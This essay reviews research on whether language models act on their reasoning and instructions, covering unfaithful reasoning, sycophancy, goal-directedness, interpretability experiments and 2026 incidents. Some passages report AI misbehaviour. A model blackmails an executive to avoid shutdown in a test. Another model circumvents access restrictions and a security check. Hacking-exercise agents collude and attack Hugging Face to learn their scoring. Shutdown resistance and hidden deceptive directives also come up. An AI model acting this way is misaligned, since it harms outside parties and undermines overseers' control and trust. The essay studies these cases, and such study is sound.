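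*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds the same problem in standard questions without planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model may answer yes to "Is the first river longer than the second?" and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Unless the model reasons very badly, at least one of its arguments cannot have determined its answer. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

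### Arguments and mere disagreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user whatever the merits of her view. Young cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. A user's opinion can be evidence, however, so an assistant that shifts towards it may be responding to a reason. About a third of the answers in Young's experiment matched the professor's opinion, and many of the questions were on graduate-level science. A student would usually be sensible to defer to a professor on such questions.

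To separate sycophancy from reasonable deference, an experimenter has to compare how a model responds to bare disagreement and to good arguments. In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions, 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly. If the user responds to every answer with only "I don't think that's right," the model abandons 40 of its correct answers and 55 of its incorrect ones. If she instead gives a sound argument against each incorrect answer, it abandons 60 of them.

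The last figure is weak evidence that the model responds to argument, since the model abandoned 55 incorrect answers without one and the argument changed only five more. The comparison has to use the same incorrect answers, because a model may be less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers and give them up more easily whatever the user writes. Abandoning 55 mistakes after a bare objection may even be reasonable, if the model was unsure of them and the objection prompted it to check.

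The experimenter also needs flawed arguments that look sound. She could write one against each of the 100 correct answers, matching the sound arguments in length and confidence. If the model also abandons 60 of these correct answers, it is responding to the presence of an argument rather than its quality. A model that can respond to evidence should abandon few correct answers after flawed arguments and most incorrect answers after sound ones, even when the user rewords the arguments.

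### Stated judgement and action

A model may also work out what it has reason to do and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looks for this with a simple gambling problem. The model faces a row of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and has to collect as much as it can in fifty presses. If it presses only the button that has done best so far, it may miss an untried button that has a higher average.

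One standard solution scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version the model wrote out, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The bonus shrinks as the model learns about a button. For a button it has never pressed, *n* is zero and the score counts as infinite, so untried buttons come first.

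Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games of fifty presses each, the model's calculations ranked the right button highest 87 per cent of the time (an appendix gives 89). In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, the "greedy action" (the introduction gives 64).

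They call this a knowing-doing gap, and it looks like receptivity without much reactivity. The model identifies what it has most reason to do but usually fails to do it, rather like Watson's weak drinker. It pressed the right button about a fifth of the time, so it would probably still satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition of weak reactivity.

The one response that Schmied and colleagues print in full does not fit this description. The model had tried the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and all the others an infinite score, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. Its action matched its conclusion, but it had misjudged which score was highest. The response counts as "knowing" because the researchers compared the scores and did not check the model's statement about which was highest.

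If most of the failures are like this one, the gap is a failure of receptivity. The model had the facts that made an untried button the best choice, but did not recognise that they favoured it. We cannot tell from one example how common such failures are. Someone could find out by checking whether the last conclusion stated in each response named the right button, and then counting how often the model pressed a different button from the one it named. Only those mismatches would show the model failing to act on its own judgement.

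The greedy failures also all concern the same kind of reason, that the model has never tried a button. A press can count as greedy only while some button is untried, because once the model has tried them all, the best tried button is the best button. When the experimenters had models try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B came close to the standard method's results, so it could evidently act on the rewards it had seen. This looks more like Milena's trouble with David, a specific blind spot in someone who otherwise responds well to reasons, than like general weakness.

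The smallest model, with two billion parameters, had a cruder tendency to press a button that appeared many times in the record of the game, even if that button gave poor rewards. How often a button appears in the record is no reason to press it, so the experimenters did find a model influenced by something irrelevant. Gemma 2 27B mostly did not have this tendency.

### Whether the reasoning produces the action

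Both readings of the gap assume that the written reasoning is connected to the action. But the model might choose a button by habit and write out the calculation only because the instructions require one. Its correct scores would then show that it can do the arithmetic, but they would not be part of the mechanism that pressed the button, so no single mechanism would have good receptivity and poor reactivity.

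Some of Schmied and colleagues' results count against this, because they show that writing out reasoning changes what the models do. With ten buttons and no written reasoning, models of all three sizes tried only about 25 per cent of the buttons. With written reasoning, the smallest tried 40 per cent and the two larger ones 65 per cent. When the researchers trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning, it did much better if it could reason at length than if it was limited to 16 or 64 tokens.

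Written reasoning might help a model even if it contains mistakes, because each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to choose. A more direct way to test whether the content matters is to alter the reasoning and leave everything else alone. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. The models could often still reach the correct answer, so their answers did not depend entirely on the text. Young reports that in one of these experiments, by Lanham and colleagues, this dependence varied a good deal from task to task.

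The same test would work for the buttons. An experimenter could stop the model after it has written its scores, swap the scores of two buttons, and let it continue. If it now presses a different button, the scores helped to produce its choice, but if it presses green whatever the scores are, it was not acting on them. She could then change only the concluding sentence, so that it names an untried button, and see whether the model presses that button. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that reasoning affects these models' choices in general, but nobody has shown that the scores affected their greedy choices.

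Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and even its largest version is small by current standards. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) includes models as recent as GPT-5.5. It measures how far a model's answers fall short of the best answers by a given standard of value, and finds a shortfall across many models and tasks. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared answers with ones that people had preferred, scoring a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Its own answers averaged 0.712, while those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.782.

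So Qwen could recognise better answers than it wrote, but that doesn't make it irrational, any more than a reader is irrational for recognising a better novel than she could write. Qian and He's formal definition has the same problem, because it compares the model with the best result that any setting of the weights could produce. On mathematics problems, where they set the ideal at a perfect score, the shortfall is just the error rate. To show that a model fails to act on what it knows, we need to compare its performance with what it can do itself.

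### Using less than full ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues make that comparison in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To measure it, they break a task into parts, test the model on each part separately, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in the separate tests.

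In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10 per cent, so it should measure several times and take an average. In a separate test, the model must estimate the height of a single block. Its errors there show how well it could have chosen the blocks for the tower.

The score places the model's actual result between two others:

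goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model using its full ability would average 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly in the separate test can still score 1, because the formula compares its performance only with its own full ability.

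Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, but most models fell short on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Conversation length did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait.

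This is close to Smith's way of finding an unexercised capacity. The model handles the part well in similar situations, so its poor performance in the larger task is probably not due to a simple lack of skill. But the larger task may also require the skill of keeping several jobs going at once. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, so confusion about the plan is unlikely. The models may still have been unable to carry out the whole plan, just as Johanna, though usually fluent, may have been unable to answer with that philosopher in the audience.

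One of the logs is a better example of judgement without action than the green button. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of equal height, and it measured each block once. It then wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed "for now", and it built a poor pair of towers. The model stated the right conclusion and did not act on it. But since it ended by writing that it would proceed, it may have judged that more measurements were not worth the effort.

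The model may have had some grounds for this. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly. Such training could leave a model with a background goal that competes with the user's. The low score would then result from weighing two goals, rather than from failing to act on a single goal. If the user had asked for a quick answer, one measurement per block might have been correct.

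The researchers also added encouragement or discouragement to the system instruction. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, though it still fell well short of its full ability. Telling it that its answer did not matter made the towers worse. The researchers treat these as opposite changes in motivation, but they differ as reasons. The encouragement adds nothing to what the model ought to do, since the task already calls for the tallest tower, while the discouragement, if true, removes much of the reason to make an effort. A drop in effort after the discouragement is therefore arguably a correct response, whereas a rise after the encouragement shows that the model had not been using ability it should already have used.

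A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changes the agent's surroundings in relevant and irrelevant ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But it was also influenced by cues that looked like goals but had no bearing on the task. An agent that heads for the right place in most settings may therefore be responding, in some of them, to cues that only look like a goal.

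### The reasons for which a system acts

Goal-directedness measures how much of its ability a model uses, but not what the model uses it for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the outcomes for the sake of which an agent acts. These outcomes are the agent's reasons for acting, though they need not be good reasons. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

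In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

To test whether Bob intended to collect the insurance, suppose he would receive the money even if he left the garage alone. Leaving it alone would then be worth 10, which is more than the 6 he would get from starting the fire, so he would have no reason to start it. This means he intended to collect the insurance. To test whether he intended to destroy the car, suppose it would be destroyed even if he left the garage alone. Leaving it alone would still be worth 0, which is less than 6, so he would start the fire anyway, which means the destruction of the car was a side effect.

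Several reasons can combine to motivate one action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the gift costs 10, so that giving is worth 8. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping the money would be worth 6, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 12, so she would not give. The full definition therefore allows sets of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would change her choice. Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair. She will also receive the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend this because it belongs to no such set.

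Nobody can read off a model's values in this way, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The experimenter guarantees that an outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one trained agent always ran to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had been throughout its training. It still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it was not running to get the coin, even though it had collected coins reliably before.

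Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, with a system instruction to get the user to say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. When the user instead asked whether to have a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, it went on hinting at a tropical fruit. The instruction stayed the same throughout, and GPT-4 stopped hinting only when the goal had already been met. The apple is the irrelevant variation. Without that case, the results would also fit a model that stops hinting whenever the user names a fruit.

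The test can also give a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations without choosing between them. GPT-4 may not have recognized the text as instructions for C-4 until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case the result is wrong. Or it may have known what the text was from the start, and the added sentence led it to give the danger more weight against being helpful, in which case the result may be right.

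One sentence both guaranteed the outcome and put the name of an explosive into the request, so either change could explain the refusal. An experimenter could separate them with another prompt in which the user names C-4 but adds that he does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refuses that too, the name explains the refusal. The apple was necessary in the banana game for much the same reason.

A system that does not change course is harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition for an agent that makes the best choice after every change and switches only when it gains from switching. Gemma 2, which kept pressing green, is not such an agent. If a model kept hinting at bananas after the user had said the word, the hint might have had no purpose, or the model might have had the purpose and continued out of habit. Ward and colleagues' demonstrations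 with GPT-4 are also single exchanges. Firm results would require repeating each one many times, as with the length limits.

### A goal against an instruction

A goal can give an agent a reason to do what another instruction forbids. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that pursues its goal despite a prohibition fails to follow an instruction, but it may still be responding to the reason its goal provides.

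An experimenter can separate the two influences by varying them independently. In an invented example, an agent handles a company's complaints. Its prompt either tells it to empty the queue by Friday or sets no target, and either forbids it to close a complaint without reading it or does not mention this. The table shows how many of the 100 runs for each combination included the agent closing unread complaints.

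| | No target | Empty the queue by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 2 | 60 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 25 |

The target makes a large difference, so the agent is not closing complaints at random. The prohibition reduces the number from 60 to 25. The agent therefore responds to both, but in a quarter of the runs with both it gives the target too much weight. If the number had stayed at 60, the prohibition would have had no effect, which would be a different fault with a different remedy. Someone who ran only the last combination could not tell the two faults apart.

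The experimenter can add Ward and colleagues' test by telling the agent that another team will empty the queue tonight, while leaving the target and the prohibition in place. If the number of runs in which the agent closes complaints drops from 25 to 2, it had been closing them to empty the queue. If the number stays at 25, the agent was probably closing them for some other reason or out of habit, and only appeared to be pursuing the target.

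The same method applies when an agent resists being switched off or replaced. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch coffee, which is its job. If someone else were certain to bring the coffee, a robot with no other goal would stop resisting. If it kept resisting, staying on might itself be one of its goals. An experiment that threatens an agent with replacement should therefore include a version in which the replacement will pursue the same goal. Otherwise, experimenters cannot tell whether the agent is resisting for the sake of its task or to stay in operation.

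Tracking a goal in this way is evidence of a capacity, in Smith's sense, to respond to what serves the goal. Where the goal conflicts with an instruction, such tracking is not evidence of competence at following instructions, and may count against it. An agent that ignored its target would never close an unread complaint to meet it, so it would obey the prohibition perfectly, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the prohibition. A competent agent lets the prohibition defeat the target when the two conflict, and still pursues the target in the ways the prohibition allows. The experimenter should therefore also count how many complaints the agent reads and resolves in the 75 runs where it obeys, since an agent that resolves none has merely stopped working.

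## Evidence from inside the network

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs cannot confirm that its right answers share one structure, as Smith requires, because separately stored answers would pass the same tests. She also cannot tell which mechanism, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, produced a given answer, since a model asked for a certain length might recite a memorised passage that happens to fit. But researchers can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, alter some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

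### Reading, adding and removing

For each token, a network computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer. Unlike the network's weights, these numbers depend on the prompt. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where a concept often corresponds to a direction.

Probing means training a simple classifier to read information from a network's activations, such as whether the prompt sets a length limit. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

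Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation means removing one, usually by setting the activations' component along it to zero. Researchers use both to test whether a direction matters to what the network does. Any large disturbance can change the output, so they compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

### One direction or several

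Early work looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates compliance from failure. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues combined a range of tasks with several types of instruction. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations on the prompt, whether its answer would comply. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks it had not seen, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on new types of instruction.

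Heo and colleagues infer that no "global" dimension marks compliance with every type of instruction. This favours a set of separate structures, but only weakly, because a simple probe could miss a shared process that leaves different traces for different instructions. The probe may also have learned only to recognise the type of instruction. If a model nearly always includes a requested keyword but often miscounts, recognising the type is enough to predict compliance fairly well on new tasks, but doesn't help with a new type. Scoring the probe separately within each type would rule out this explanation. Another of their findings counts against the explanation: the direction the probe found had more to do with how a prompt was worded than with how hard the task or instruction was. The direction would then reflect the sensitivity to rewording that behavioural experiments also find.

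When Heo and colleagues steered the models along the direction, compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. They measured this on the same data they had used to train the probe, so the gain on new prompts may be smaller.

Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a direction for each instruction, such as a limit on length, by taking the difference between a model's activations on requests with and without it. Adding this difference to the activations made models follow the instruction more often when it was in the prompt, and could make them follow it even when it was not. Directions for several instructions worked together. These results don't show whether the network handles each instruction separately or has one general process for acting on them, because the method builds one direction per instruction and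 would produce separate directions in either case.

Ablation would be a better test. Suppose that removing one component made a model ignore instructions about length, format and language, but it could still write fluently and repeat the instructions. That component would be a good candidate for a common structure.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that reasoning step by step before answering often made models worse at following simple constraints. It links this to a drop in attention to the words of the instruction after reasoning. Attention is the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens when computing the next one. A fault like this could affect every kind of instruction, so it doesn't help decide whether instruction-following depends on one structure or many. The link is also only a correlation until someone shows that restoring the attention restores compliance.

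### A shared workspace

The most extensive study of what a network does with such information is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and one small shared workspace whose contents all of them can use.

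Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They calculate how a small change to the activations at an intermediate layer would alter the final layer, at that token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. Call the activations *h*, the table of average effects *J*, and the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores *W*. Leaving out a normalising step, the lens gives each word its score in

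*W J h*

The top words are those that these activations tend to make the model write, sooner or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a few such directions. It accounts for no more than a tenth of their variation.

When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations without changing anything else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

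They also built ordinary probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped it from acting through the J-space. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little to do with how the network reaches its answer, which is a reason for caution about Heo and colleagues' direction too.

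The strongest evidence for shared structure comes from swapping one concept for another across many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several processes must have been using the same representation. The researchers tried 192 such swaps, with sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Either the network handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens finds the wrong directions for them. The evidence for shared structure is therefore weakest for length limits, which consist of number words.

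These swaps change what a question is about but not the request itself. One demonstration comes closer to acting on an instruction. The prompt gave a history of choices that ended in A, stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. Depending on the outcome, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space, and swapping them reversed the choice. Unlike the gambling experiments with Gemma 2, this intervention shows that the assessment helped produce the action, though only in one pair of prompts.

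Gurnee and colleagues also removed the model's ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words it was about to write, and tested it on fourteen tasks. Its performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. It fell sharply on translation, summarising, writing sonnets and questions that needed an unspoken step. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. In its summary of the research, Anthropic writes that Claude "still interacted normally" without its J-space.

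None of the fourteen tasks measures whether a model keeps to stated constraints. But a model that still picks an option when told to is following an instruction, so following at least some simple instructions doesn't seem to require the removed directions. Running IFEval with the J-space ablated would show whether following limits on length and format requires them. If performance fell on every type of instruction but not on control tasks of equal difficulty, that would be evidence for one general structure.

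### Stating a number and using it

The hundred prompts in the earlier example left unclear whether a model uses the same process to state a length requirement and to write the answer. In an experiment on eleven passages broken into lines of even width, the two processes differed.

The model broke its lines at about the right column when asked to continue a passage, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions. It answered F when asked for the first letter of the number. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties. The model's answers changed to 65 and S, but its line breaks stayed where they were.

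Much the same happened with a passage in Spanish. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In this case, the word for the language was in the J-space while the model continued the passage, but it did not affect what the model wrote.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the same weights contain at least two mechanisms that use the same information, and the wording of the request determines which one operates. So the doubt about the hundred prompts was justified. The finding is evidence that the model uses separate structures to state a length and to match one. It may not apply to explicit limits, because matching the width of earlier lines is more like continuing a pattern than obeying a command.

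The study directly compares instructions in only one example task. The model needed J-space directions in earlier layers to suppress mention of a concept, but not to name it. Naming the concept required directions in later layers. This limited evidence suggests that obeying "Don't mention it" and obeying "Name it" depend on partly different structures.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) says the study "decisively" established that processes analogous to human deliberation determine what models write. The results support only the narrower claim that such processes determine some of what a model writes on tasks that need an intermediate conclusion, and even on those tasks nearly a third of the swaps failed. Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. It is also limited to single tokens and doesn't show how they fit together, so a researcher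 who saw "three" and "sentences" in a readout could not tell whether the network represented a limit on its answer or a fact about the input text.

### Instructions about what to think

Several of the experiments tested the effect of instructions by telling the model what to hold in mind while it copied an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the top word in the J-space partway through "crookedly" was "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared.

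For the category and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target in the prompt without any instruction had nearly the same effect as telling the model to focus on it. Most of the response was therefore to the word rather than to the command, even though the model appeared to be acting on the instruction itself. "Do not think about X" left the target about as prominent as a bare mention did. However, telling the model that the target was irrelevant to its task reduced the target's presence well below that level in every model tested. So the instruction does have some influence of its own, though it depends on phrasing. On a third task, which was to count the characters in a line silently, Opus 4.5's precision ranged from 14 to 56 per cent across phrasings with much the same meaning. These results do not favour either one general structure or a set of them.

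When the model failed to suppress a concept, other words appeared as well: across forty concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" did so in 82 per cent. In the base model, which had only been trained to predict text, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Perhaps the trained model recognised that it was failing and could not stop, which would be receptivity without reactivity. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, causes these words. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare. Instructions worded so that suppression sometimes succeeds would provide them. If "damn" appeared just as often after successful suppression, it would not be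 a response to failure.

The J-space also holds only a few things at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were present in the J-space at any point, and that number did not grow as the list went on. The model could hold two simple concepts together, but it struggled with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. A limit like this might help explain why models omit requirements when a prompt contains hundreds. It can't be the whole explanation, because attention lets the network go back to any earlier part of the prompt. The experiment also used lists of words, not instructions.

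### Masked or missing

Suppose a model writes five sentences whatever limit the user sets. Researchers then find a direction that, when added to the model's activations, makes it write three sentences when the user asks for three. The model may have been able to keep to limits all along, with a capacity masked by a trained habit of long answers, or the added direction may have supplied something the model lacked.

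A single success is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers should add the same direction every time and vary the instruction. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes, measured in number of sentences.

| Instruction | Nothing added | Direction P added | Direction Q added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Three sentences | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Four sentences | 5 | 4 | 3 |
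| No limit | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Q supplies the length itself, so the user's request doesn't explain why the model writes three sentences. Because P is the same whether the user asks for two sentences or four, the difference between those answers must come from how the network processed the prompt. The network had encoded the limit and contained a process that could use it.

Even P does not prove that the network already had the capacity. A woman with a severed nerve cannot move her hand, even when she decides to. An implant that carries the signal past the cut would let her move it, but she did not have that ability before the implant. P might likewise supply a connection that the network lacked.

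If the capacity was masked, something in the unaltered network was blocking it, and removing that should be enough. Suppose researchers ablate a direction connected with long answers, add nothing, and the model then writes two, three or four sentences as asked, while ablating random directions has no such effect. Whatever produces those answers was already in the network. But removing is not sharply different from adding, because subtracting a direction is the same as adding its opposite, and it can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. So the researchers also need ordinary prompts, perhaps reworded ones, on which the unaltered model keeps to the limit. If its activations on those prompts resemble those after the ablation, and the same components produce the right length in both cases, the capacity was masked. If the model never succeeds on ordinary prompts and does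 so only when a direction is added, the intervention has supplied at least part of what was missing.

By this standard, some of Stolfo and colleagues' results are like Q. When their direction produces a short answer for a user who never asked for one, it has supplied the content of the instruction. Supplying that content may also explain part of the gain when the instruction is present. Heo and colleagues' direction is more like P, because it helps with several types of instruction and so can hardly contain the content of each, but its effect was small. The alteration that made Llama 3.1 8B follow the system message more often would suggest a masked capacity if it still did so after the two requirements were swapped.

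Gurnee and colleagues say one of their ablations brought out a concealed tendency. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in none of 180 runs. After they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13. Recognising the test may have masked the tendency. But the ablation also removed information that bears on what the model has reason to do, because a threat in a fiction harms nobody. In that respect, it resembles a relevant variation made inside the network.

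Their last experiment raises the same problem for training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which applied principles from Anthropic's written constitution for its models. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. On reports about a software bug that an agent had invented, the average dishonesty score (1 is the most dishonest) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The training evidently led the model to use something that the untrained model was not using in this test.

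It is less clear whether the training created a capacity. The untrained model had written the reflections itself with the principles in its prompt, so it could already apply them when someone supplied them. This suggests that it had a capacity it did not use unprompted. The reflections don't directly show whether it could also report honestly. The researchers could test that by putting the same principles in the untrained model's prompt and asking for the report.

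In a second test, the system instruction gave the model a professional role with a hidden directive to deceive the user. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating the directions for these concepts raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48, so the untrained model must already have been using some of the concepts. The trained model still scored much lower when both were ablated, so much of the improvement did not depend on these directions. The improvement consisted mostly of refusing the directive and telling the user about it, which would have counted against the trained model on a measure of compliance with the system instruction alone.

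## What deployed agents have done with their instructions

In 2026, AI developers and outside investigators published accounts of agents that departed from their instructions in ways nobody had planned. The agents worked inside companies or in safety tests rather than for customers, but they had real tools, and some of their actions affected people outside those settings.

An agent that doesn't follow an instruction may have misjudged what the instruction required, like Watson's reckless drinker. It may instead have judged correctly but acted otherwise, like the weak drinker, or been unable to comply, like the compulsive drinker.

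### A result posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work unattended for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model found a significant improvement, spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, and submitted its result on GitHub.

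OpenAI's account includes none of the model's reasoning from this episode, so several explanations are possible. The model may have lost track of the Slack rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Or the model may have remembered the rule but thought that the contest's instructions overrode it, which would be a mistake about authority. It may also have known that it should not post on GitHub and done so anyway. The hour of effort is some evidence for this, because a block on outside access suggests that the owner doesn't want uploads. But an agent might also treat a block as a technical fault to fix.

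In a clearer episode from the same account, a security check stopped the model while it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got around the check and said that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and to the user. It had evidently recognised the check as a barrier, but it may still have thought the task justified bypassing it.

Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission because they could not get past the restrictions. Their not posting is no evidence of competence if they would have posted with an open connection. An evaluator would have to give them unrestricted access to a dummy version of GitHub to find out whether the Slack rule influenced them at all.

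The dummy site would also help her diagnose the newer model's failure. She could run the original task fifty times and, just before the model posts, copy the run and ask the copy where it may post its results. Asking only the copy keeps the question from affecting the original. She could then run the task another fifty times with a reminder of the Slack rule at the same point, and try fifty other long tasks that contain similar rules. The table shows invented results for three models, as numbers out of fifty.

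| | Misjudges | Judges rightly, acts otherwise | Cannot comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule in the original task | 40 | 15 | 49 |
| States the rule correctly when asked | 8 | 49 | 49 |
| Breaks the rule after a reminder | 2 | 14 | 48 |
| Breaks similar rules in other tasks | 38 | 9 | 47 |

The first model mostly needs a reminder. The other two can state the rule and still break it. The second usually follows such rules, so it probably has the capacity to follow them but sometimes fails to exercise it. The third probably lacks that capacity.

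OpenAI has also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, but to see whether new monitoring would catch the misbehaviour. It warns that the model may not repeat the act in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. Randomness is no obstacle to an evaluator who wants to know how often the model breaks a rule, but an imperfect reconstruction is more of a problem because it may change what the model has reason to do.

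### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. The agents were also supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

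Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to know how the exercises were scored. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and the classifiers found this motive in 97 of them. The attackers believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any result they had reached by another route, but OpenAI was not running this check.

The recorded reasoning often shows that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. This fits the second diagnosis, in which the agent judges correctly but acts against its judgment. However, METR scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts for this purpose, so it is unclear how many of the 700 had the same thought.

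Other agents may have misjudged who had authority over them. For 25 of the 100, the motives included an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR suggests that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But another agent had no more authority to change the task than the writer of a web page has to direct a model summarising it.

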